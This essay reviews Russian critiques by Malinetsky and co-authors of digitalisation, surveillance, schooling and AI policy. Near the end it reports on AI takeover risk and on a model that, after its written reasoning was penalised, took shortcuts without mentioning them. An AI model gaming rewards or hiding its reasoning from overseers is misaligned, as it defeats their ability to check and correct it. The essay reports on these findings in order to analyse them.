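NeMoskva's *Is it possible to get rid of electronic surveillance?* (2024) reports that the authorities use digital tools especially against people who are unhappy with the system and oppose the war. It also acknowledges that the danger of terrorism, the usual justification, is real.

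Other scholars in Russia have examined surveillance within the country. Balayan and Tomin (2021), in *Политические эффекты цифровой трансформации городского управления*, analysed Moscow's city government using the idea of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from data about people's behaviour. Criticism has become more dangerous since 2022, so caution may explain Malinetsky's silence about domestic surveillance in his latest texts, but it is a weaker explanation for his silence in those of 2017 and 2020. His premise that Russia has other tasks, above all a new industrialization, doesn't make such surveillance irrelevant, because a state can industrialize and watch its citizens at the same time, as the Soviet Union did.

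His campaign for domestic electronics could even make such surveillance easier by reducing Russia's shortage of chips. The sociologist David Khumaryan, in *Is Russia Heading Towards Digital Stalinism?* (2022), expected digital technology to tighten state control, but thought that shortages of chips and programmers would limit this. He cites estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 IT specialists left Russia in the first half of 2022, out of a software workforce of 500,000 to one million.

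### Clip thinking and the eight-second claim

Malinetsky and Ivanov think the main threat of the digital economy is that it makes people "simpler" and so easier to manipulate. They blame what Russians call clip thinking, the habit of taking in information in short fragments without analysing it. A child who learns that one click brings a condensed clip of information never practises working out what it means, and they expect such a child to lose creativity and follow set procedures. They also say that people "outsource" their memory to devices, so that their knowledge ends up outside them, like a crayfish's skeleton.

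Malinetsky and Ivanov cite figures on attention to show that people are changing. They write that attention lasted 30 seconds in the middle of the twentieth century, and that a Microsoft study found it had recently fallen from 12 seconds to 8. The last two numbers appear in a 2015 report by Microsoft Canada, but Microsoft took them from the website Statistic Brain, which listed the US National Center for Biotechnology Information and the Associated Press among its sources. The BBC journalist Simon Maybin asked both, and neither could find any research behind the figures. He published this in March 2017, nine months before Malinetsky and Ivanov's article appeared.

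There is better evidence that people have become more restless. The psychologist Gloria Mark found that people at work stayed on one screen for about two and a half minutes in 2004, and for about 47 seconds in more recent studies. But these figures measure how often people switch screens, and people may still be able to concentrate for longer when they want to.

The concern is common among Russian scholars. Levashov and Grebnyak (2025), in *На пороге цифровой цивилизации* ("On the Threshold of Digital Civilization"), also warn of "clip consciousness" and weaker analytical thinking. In the national survey they use, the share of Russians who consider news on social networks and blogs broadly true rose from 37 to 47 per cent between 2023 and 2024. They suspect personalised news feeds contributed. But trust in television and radio also rose, from 47 to 53 per cent, so the internet can't fully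 explain the change.

Malinetsky's evidence is often anecdotal. The 2025 article describes a lecture to about 250 first-year physics students at Moscow State University. None had heard of the Persian poet and mathematician Omar Khayyam, and only five had read *The Three Musketeers*. He has no comparable count for earlier students, and students who haven't read the novel may still think clearly.

### Schools without teachers

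In their 2026 article, Ivanov and Malinetsky describe the decline of schooling as the "paradox of removing the teacher". They cite a teachers' union that puts the shortage at 250,000, against 681,693 teachers at work. On these figures, more than a quarter of the teachers needed are missing. They also quote the mathematician Alexei Savvateev, who thinks between a third and a half of teaching posts are empty. They blame education officials who believed computers would replace people.

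However, the shortage alone doesn't show that computers caused it. The 2025 article offers a simpler explanation, which is that private tutoring is easier and pays better than working in a school. Both articles say that more than half of Russian pupils use tutors.

Ivanov and Malinetsky's second piece of evidence is remote schooling during the pandemic, which they say most teachers and pupils regard as lost time. Research from the Netherlands, where internet access is very good, supports them. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared the test results of about 350,000 primary pupils before and after an eight-week closure. The pupils had fallen behind by about a fifth of a school year, roughly the length of the closure, so they had learned little or nothing at home.

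Their third is cheating. During the 2025 exam season, Russians spent 158 million roubles on tiny earpieces from online marketplaces. Cheating with an earpiece is an old trick that requires only a helper with a phone, but AI can take the helper's place. The article says AI doesn't yet program very well. That was already out of date in 2026, so the problem is larger than the article suggests.

International test results are less gloomy than the "catastrophe" described in the 2025 article. The article's own table of 2018 mathematics results for 15-year-olds shows Russia with 488 points, against an average of 489 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the article, NATO countries have defeated the Soviet system of education in all the post-Soviet states. Yet Estonia, a post-Soviet NATO member, came eighth in the world with 523 points. It has also put computers into its schools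 more eagerly than almost any other country.

Experiments suggest that the effect of AI tools on learning depends heavily on their design. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used textbooks and notes, another used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group.

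*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from Harvard, where 194 physics students learned one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through problems step by step. Their median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, and Harvard students are unusually capable. Still, the result contradicts the 2026 article's unqualified claim that teachers, not machines, should teach pupils.

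### Semenov's "extended personality"

The mathematician Alexei Semenov (2023), in *Искусственный интеллект в обществе* ("Artificial Intelligence in Society"), starts from the same facts as Malinetsky and reaches the opposite conclusion. He follows the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that how people think depends on their information tools. Semenov says that a person today "remembers" hundreds of telephone numbers by storing them in the cloud. He considers this memory the person's own, and thinks others are right to count on it when they expect a call. In his view, the skill that matters is asking the right question and picking out the useful answer. He recalls that Socrates feared writing would destroy knowledge. Semenov had campaigned for decades to allow simple calculators in the ninth-grade mathematics exam, and he welcomes the October 2023 decision to do so.

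Semenov and Malinetsky would judge the Turkish experiment differently. Semenov's standard favours the practice sessions, where the chatbot helped, because people will have such tools in real life. For Malinetsky, the better test is the exam without AI, which showed what the pupils actually knew. Semenov has the stronger case for routine calculations. But people need knowledge of their own to pick out the useful answer, and pupils who let a chatbot solve their problems may never acquire it.

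Semenov also mentions that the digital environment constantly collects information about people, including through cameras across cities. He treats this as part of the moving boundary between a person and their surroundings. Malinetsky's first warning applies fully here, because a company can read memories stored in the cloud, hand them to the police or cut off access to them, which it can't do with a notebook that its owner keeps in a drawer. After 2022, Western suppliers cut off many Russian customers from their cloud services.

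## How the critique carries over to AI policy

Malinetsky first applied his critique to AI in 2020, when he examined the national AI strategy that President Putin had approved in October 2019. He again complained that officials had written it without scientists and hadn't said what Russia would get out of it. In 2025 and 2026, after chatbots had spread, he and his co-authors also addressed AI itself, arguing that people should treat it as an assistant with a limited set of tasks.

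### The worker and the wizard

The strategy defined artificial intelligence as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and does particular tasks at least as well as people. Its list of "promising methods" included work towards universal or "strong" AI that would solve all kinds of tasks on its own. Malinetsky restated both ideas in everyday terms. He described the first, weak AI, as an ideal worker like Balda in Pushkin's tale, who slaves for a stingy priest, and strong AI as an all-powerful wizard who can go "I know not where" and fetch "I know not what".

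The joke about the wizard worked better in 2020 than it does now, because a single general-purpose model can write software, translate and prove theorems. The reference to Balda is still apt. In Pushkin's tale, Balda takes his wages in flicks to the priest's forehead, and the priest loses his wits at the third. Malinetsky didn't mention this ending, but it fits his later fear that people will lose skills by handing their thinking to machines.

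His more serious objection was that the strategy made support for research its first task. The United States and China, he wrote, were aiming at mass use in homes and industry, especially in services. The Russian strategy covered research, regulation and training but included no concrete results and no definition of the place Russia should occupy in the world. To show what was at stake, he cited a forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would add over $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He wrote that $7 trillion of this would go to the United States, but the forecast gave that figure for China.

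Malinetsky's objection to research seems at odds with his earlier criticism. In 2017 he and Ivanov complained that the Digital Economy programme left out systematic basic research, which they considered essential to technological independence. His essay *Реабилитируйте науку!* ("Rehabilitate Science!", 2024) suggests how the two complaints fit together. He estimates that for every rouble spent on basic research, applied research costs 10 and development 100. Russia closed most of its applied institutes in the 1990s, so he compares its science to a car without an engine or wheels. On this view, a strategy that funds only research will produce only papers.

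### Review by scientists

Malinetsky blames weak strategies on the way the state prepares them. Ministries exist to carry out policy and rarely have institutes that can study strategic questions, while scientists usually see a strategy only after publication, when they can't change much. The Academy of Sciences has been the state's chief expert body since 2014. But according to the 2020 article, it has lost its institutes, gets too little money for reviews and has no defined role in government decisions. The Academy didn't see the digital, AI or electronics documents in advance. Malinetsky wants scientists to review strategies before the state adopts them. In 2017 he and Ivanov also wanted experts to review technologies while engineers were still creating them.

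Malinetsky and Ivanov's main example was the management of the Digital Economy programme. A government commission supervised it, two ministries ran its five areas and distributed budget money, and the government's Analytical Centre served as the project office. Nine companies and agencies, including Yandex, Sberbank and Rosatom, were to found a non-profit organisation that would set up working groups and assess the results. Malinetsky and Ivanov objected that this arrangement created several decision-making centres and gave the Academy no role.

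They contrasted it with the Soviet atomic project. The Special Committee of August 1945 had nine members, among them the physicists Igor Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, and eight of the eleven people on its Technical Council came from the Academy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. In the 2024 essay Malinetsky compares the state of Russian electronics with that of nuclear weapons in 1945, and calls for a special ministry for computing.

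This history overstates the influence of scientists. Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, chaired the Special Committee, and Kapitsa, who quarrelled with him, had left it by the end of 1945. The project also relied on prison labour and on intelligence about the American bomb. Unlike an AI strategy, it had a single task and an unmistakable test of success.

Malinetsky and Ivanov also recall that administrators held back Soviet cybernetics and genetics. But the 1948 meeting that condemned genetics was a session of the agricultural academy, under its president, Trofim Lysenko. He had Stalin's support, so the episode reflects political pressure as much as bad science, but it still shows that an academy can give the wrong answer.

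*Цифровизация 2020-х и кибернетизация 1960-х* ("Digitalization in the 2020s and Cybernetization in the 1960s"; Danilov-Danilyan, 2022) describes a case with less coercion. In the 1960s an institute of the Academy led an attempt to calculate an optimal plan for the whole Soviet economy. The economists expected the same calculation to produce prices that would lead each factory to follow the plan. This works in a linear planning problem, where each scarce resource gets a "shadow price" equal to what one more unit would add. But the real economy includes all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to build a plant, and then prices that lead factories to follow the plan may not exist. According to Danilov-Danilyan, nobody at the Academy's debate on the plan in November 1966 asked whether the models suited their purpose, and three decades of work brought nothing close to the promised result.

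Ivanov and Malinetsky take a more hopeful view of the same period. They believe that if ministries had not blocked OGAS, a proposed nationwide computer system for economic planning, the internet would probably have been Soviet and Russia would now be an AI superpower. Danilov-Danilyan's account makes this doubtful, since faster computers could not have fixed an inaccurate model of the economy.

Malinetsky's own description of the Academy raises another difficulty. In the 2024 essay he calls it a "club" of almost 1,500 people, busy with elections and clans. He also recalls that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov argued on television for releasing the institutes from the Academy's control. Velikhov had led the Academy's information technology department since its founding, so the Academy's senior figure in computing supported a reform that Malinetsky considers ruinous. Scientific review can catch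 errors that a ministry would miss, but its conclusions may depend on which scientists are chosen as reviewers.

Danilov-Danilyan doesn't mention Malinetsky, and nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Malinetsky's views on AI.

### Blockchain as a test case

Malinetsky's example of ignored scientific advice is blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central owner. In his 2020 account, large state companies bought computer farms to "mine" bitcoin (earn new coins by doing the calculations that secure the record). Scientists explained that the technology suited drug and arms deals, some unusual contracts and certain notarial work, but enthusiasts drowned them out. As evidence that the scientists had been right, he said that owners had scrapped the farms or sold them cheaply, Russia had banned the circulation of cryptocurrency, and blockchain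 had been forgotten.

Much of this verdict was wrong or soon became wrong. A law signed in July 2020 banned Russian residents from accepting cryptocurrency as payment from January 2021, but they could still own, buy and sell it. In August 2024 Russia passed laws that legalised mining from that November and allowed trials of cryptocurrency in foreign trade. Registered firms can mine on an industrial scale, although the government has banned mining in some regions short of electricity. By 2025, industry estimates ranked Russia second to the United States in bitcoin mining. The government's 2023 list of cross-cutting technologies, reproduced in Malinetsky's 2024 essay, still included distributed ledgers.

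He was closer to the truth about blockchain's other uses. The shipping company Maersk and IBM closed their blockchain platform for tracking cargo after too few firms in the industry joined, and the Australian stock exchange gave up a blockchain replacement for its settlement system in 2022. Even Russia's reversal on cryptocurrency partly supports his view. The state wanted cryptocurrency for foreign trade because sanctions had blocked ordinary bank payments, and he had said it suited deals that have to avoid banks.

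Ivanov and Malinetsky repeated the negative verdict in 2026, calling cryptocurrency mining a pyramid built on distrust of state finance, but did not mention that Russia had legalised mining. The example is a poor test of scientific review because Malinetsky's evidence for what "scientists" had said was a collection from his own conference, so he was judging his colleagues' forecast himself. A review with dated predictions that someone else checked later would be more convincing.

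### The strategy and the draft law in 2026

Putin amended the AI strategy in February 2024, and the new version addresses part of the 2020 complaint by setting numerical targets. Organisations are to spend at least 850 billion roubles a year on AI by 2030, up from 123 billion in 2022. The number of AI specialists graduating each year is to rise from about 3,000 to 15,500, and the share of citizens who trust AI from 55 to 80 per cent. A government could meet the trust target through advertising, without making any system more reliable. The targets also give little indication of which products Russia will make, a question Malinetsky raised about electronics too.

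Until recently Russia regulated AI mainly through local experiments, beginning in Moscow in July 2020. In March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft framework law, meant to take effect in September 2027. It includes a category of "trusted" models for government systems and critical infrastructure. These models would have to pass security checks and enter a state register. The Academy has also begun to give its opinion, with a resolution on AI in science, industry and government that its presidium adopted in November 2025.

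Malinetsky often illustrates Russia's lag with the claim that it spends 350 times less on AI than China, but he dates the figure inconsistently. His chapter in *Технологический суверенитет* gives it for 2022, the 2024 essay for "the present", and the 2026 article also for the present, but with a reference to an index for 2020. The figure can't describe total spending. If Russian organisations spent 123 billion roubles on AI in 2022, 350 times as much would be 43 trillion roubles, or about $630 billion at that year's exchange rate, which is more than the roughly $460 billion China spent on all research and development. The figure may fit some narrower category, such as venture investment. China does spend far more than Russia, but budgets shouldn't be based on the 350-fold figure.

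### An assistant with a list of tasks

Ivanov and Malinetsky hold that AI should be a helper with clearly defined jobs, not a "master" or a "joker". They don't explain the word "joker". In card games it can stand in for any other card, and in Malinetsky's earlier work on nonlinear systems it means a region where a system may make a sudden, unpredictable jump. Both senses fit, since a system that can take over any job may cause surprises in all of them. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina also want an assistant whose abilities people have defined and regulated.

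Malinetsky makes the best case for such limits when he discusses nuclear weapons in his 2025 chapter. Warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening, and disaster was avoided because a human was involved in the decision. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Malinetsky also cites Stanisław Lem, the Polish science-fiction writer and philosopher, who observed that incredibly fast systems also make mistakes incredibly fast.

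Malinetsky adds that AI "hallucinates". His example is Google's chatbot, which credited the James Webb telescope with a discovery that astronomers had made earlier, after which the company lost $100 billion in market value. He says scientists questioned the chatbot at a press conference, but the mistake was in an advertisement. He also argues that AI can only choose the best of the existing solutions and fails when something unprecedented happens. This argument is out of date, because AI has helped settle open problems in mathematics, which had no existing solutions to choose from.

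However, none of these texts contains the list of tasks or specifies who would maintain it. Such a list would also go out of date quickly. The 2026 article's low assessment of AI's programming was outdated when it appeared, since the 2025 chapter had already reported that ChatGPT wrote better code than novice developers. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer, supervising an AI model, had converted about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. A list based on the article's assessment would have excluded AI from work it could already do.

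The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists uses that are banned, such as social scoring, and risky uses that must meet conditions, such as hiring, but leaves most others free. Ivanov and Malinetsky's model requires approval for new uses, so lawmakers would have to foresee the useful ones rather than the dangerous ones. This makes sense for missile forces or power stations, where a new use can wait, but in office work almost everything would need a permit.

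Military competition makes any such list harder to keep to. Ivanov and Malinetsky expressly leave military applications out of the 2026 article. Yet in the 2025 chapter Malinetsky expects combat robots to become more autonomous, because the enemy will jam their links to human operators. He therefore predicts that armies will give machines more tasks in warfare, where he most wants a human to decide.

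### Counting the unlikely disaster

Ivanov and Malinetsky base their caution on a rule from risk management, which they trace to marine insurance in the fifteenth century. List the N possible outcomes of a project, multiply the gain or loss x of each by its probability p, and add up the results:

S = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The project with the larger S is the better choice. They warn that managers tend to cross out scenarios they consider very bad or almost impossible, and that this has often led to serious trouble.

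Suppose that a ministry can let AI decide on benefit claims alone, or let it advise officials who make the decisions. Full automation saves more money, but in the rare event of a hidden fault it does far more damage before anyone notices. With invented figures:

| | No fault (98%) | Hidden fault (2%) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | +100 | −6,000 | −22 |
| AI advises officials | +60 | −100 | +56.8 |

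A manager who dismisses the fault as too unlikely compares 100 with 60 and chooses full automation. With the fault included, full automation loses money on average, and the assistant is clearly better.

The answer depends on a probability nobody knows. In this example the two options are equal when the chance of a fault is about 0.67 per cent. Full automation is better at 0.5 per cent, and the assistant is better at 1 per cent. An insurer could count wrecks over many voyages, but a new AI system has no such record. Ivanov and Malinetsky admit that p, x and N are uncertain and expect the estimates to improve with time, but later improvement is little help with a disaster that can happen only once. They don't estimate any of these quantities for AI.

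The formula also leaves out the risk of ruin, which their own historical example illustrates. They recall that trading houses shared the risk because none could afford a failed expedition alone. A house that owns one ship has the same S as a house that owns a tenth of each of ten similar ships, but losing one ship can ruin only the first. Avoiding ruin is therefore a separate reason to keep AI away from irreversible decisions, even where S looks favourable.

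### The intellectual cross

The worst scenario in the 2026 article is Ivanov's "intellectual cross", a graph of human and machine IQ over time in which the two lines cross. At first people teach AI. When the two are roughly equal, they learn from each other. After a point of no return, AI has the strategic advantage and people become its servants or slaves, if it still needs them. Ivanov and Malinetsky put Nobel laureates at 140–150 and some AI systems at 150–160, though they add that life isn't an IQ contest.

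They illustrate machine learning with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. They say it had never seen a human game, but that version had started from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone and beat that version by 89 games to 11. The corrected account fits Ivanov's graph better, because the later program no longer needed people to teach it as they had taught the earlier one.

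But being better at Go, or at IQ tests, doesn't give a machine power over anyone. Ivanov and Malinetsky argue that AI won't seize power by itself, but that people will help it gain power because some always side with the winner. Their scenario is therefore partly about officials and companies that would gain by giving AI more authority. Other researchers think that AI could also gain power against its makers' wishes. Forbes Australia reports in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. If he is right, Ivanov and Malinetsky are too confident when they write that AI can become a master only if people let it.

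### The objection to trusted AI

Ivanov and Malinetsky are scornful of "trusted AI", the Russian policy term for AI that is supposed to be reliable, safe, transparent, accountable and ethical. They remark that neither philosophers nor wizards ever dreamed of such systems. They compare AI with Windows XP, which by their figures had 45 million lines of code and one error in every 2,000, or 22,500 errors. With enormous effort, programmers could in principle find and correct them all. A neural network instead learns from examples, and its behaviour depends on numerical "weights" set during training. Ivanov and Malinetsky say that we don't know these weights and can't correct what we dislike. Engineers can in fact read every weight, but they seldom know what a particular one contributes, so they can't search for a fault as they would in Windows code. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina present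 this learning from examples as the attraction of AI, since nobody has to program it.

Their mathematical argument concerns small changes in the input. They describe recognition as finding the stored pattern closest to the data, and compare it to solving z³ = 1 by Newton's method. This equation has three solutions among the complex numbers: 1, −0.5+0.866i and −0.5−0.866i. Newton's method starts from a guess z and repeatedly replaces it with

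z − (z³ − 1)/(3z²)

until the value settles on a solution. A start at 0.707+0.707i reaches 1, the nearest solution. A start at 0.5+0.866i reaches −0.5−0.866i, the farthest of the three. Much smaller differences can matter too: −0.8 leads to 1, but −0.8+0.01i leads to −0.5+0.866i. The regions that lead to each solution have fractal borders, which remain intricate at any magnification.

Neural networks can be just as sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network that had recognised the panda then classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. The comparison with Newton's method is still only an analogy, because a network that classifies a picture isn't running that method and its categories don't necessarily have fractal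 borders. Even in Newton's method, every starting point close enough to a solution leads to that solution, so the sensitivity is confined to the borders.

The analogy fails most clearly on whether a network can be corrected. In Newton's method the equation fixes the borders, but further training can move a network's borders. When Goodfellow and his co-authors also trained a handwritten-digit network on deliberately altered images, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Ivanov and Malinetsky are therefore wrong that nobody can correct a network, although the correction in this case was only partial.

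Training can also hide a fault. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that when it penalised a model for taking shortcuts, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An inspector who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved.

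The objection is strongest against the official Russian definition. The 2024 version of the AI strategy requires trusted technologies to exclude the possibility of harm to people, a standard that no car or medicine could meet either. A regulator could instead certify a system for one task, with a measured error rate and a person responsible for the result. This is feasible for a network that reads chest X-rays, because doctors can test it on thousands of images with known diagnoses. It is much harder for a chatbot that answers any question. A regulator could most easily certify as trusted an AI like Ivanov and Malinetsky's assistant, which has a fixed list of jobs.
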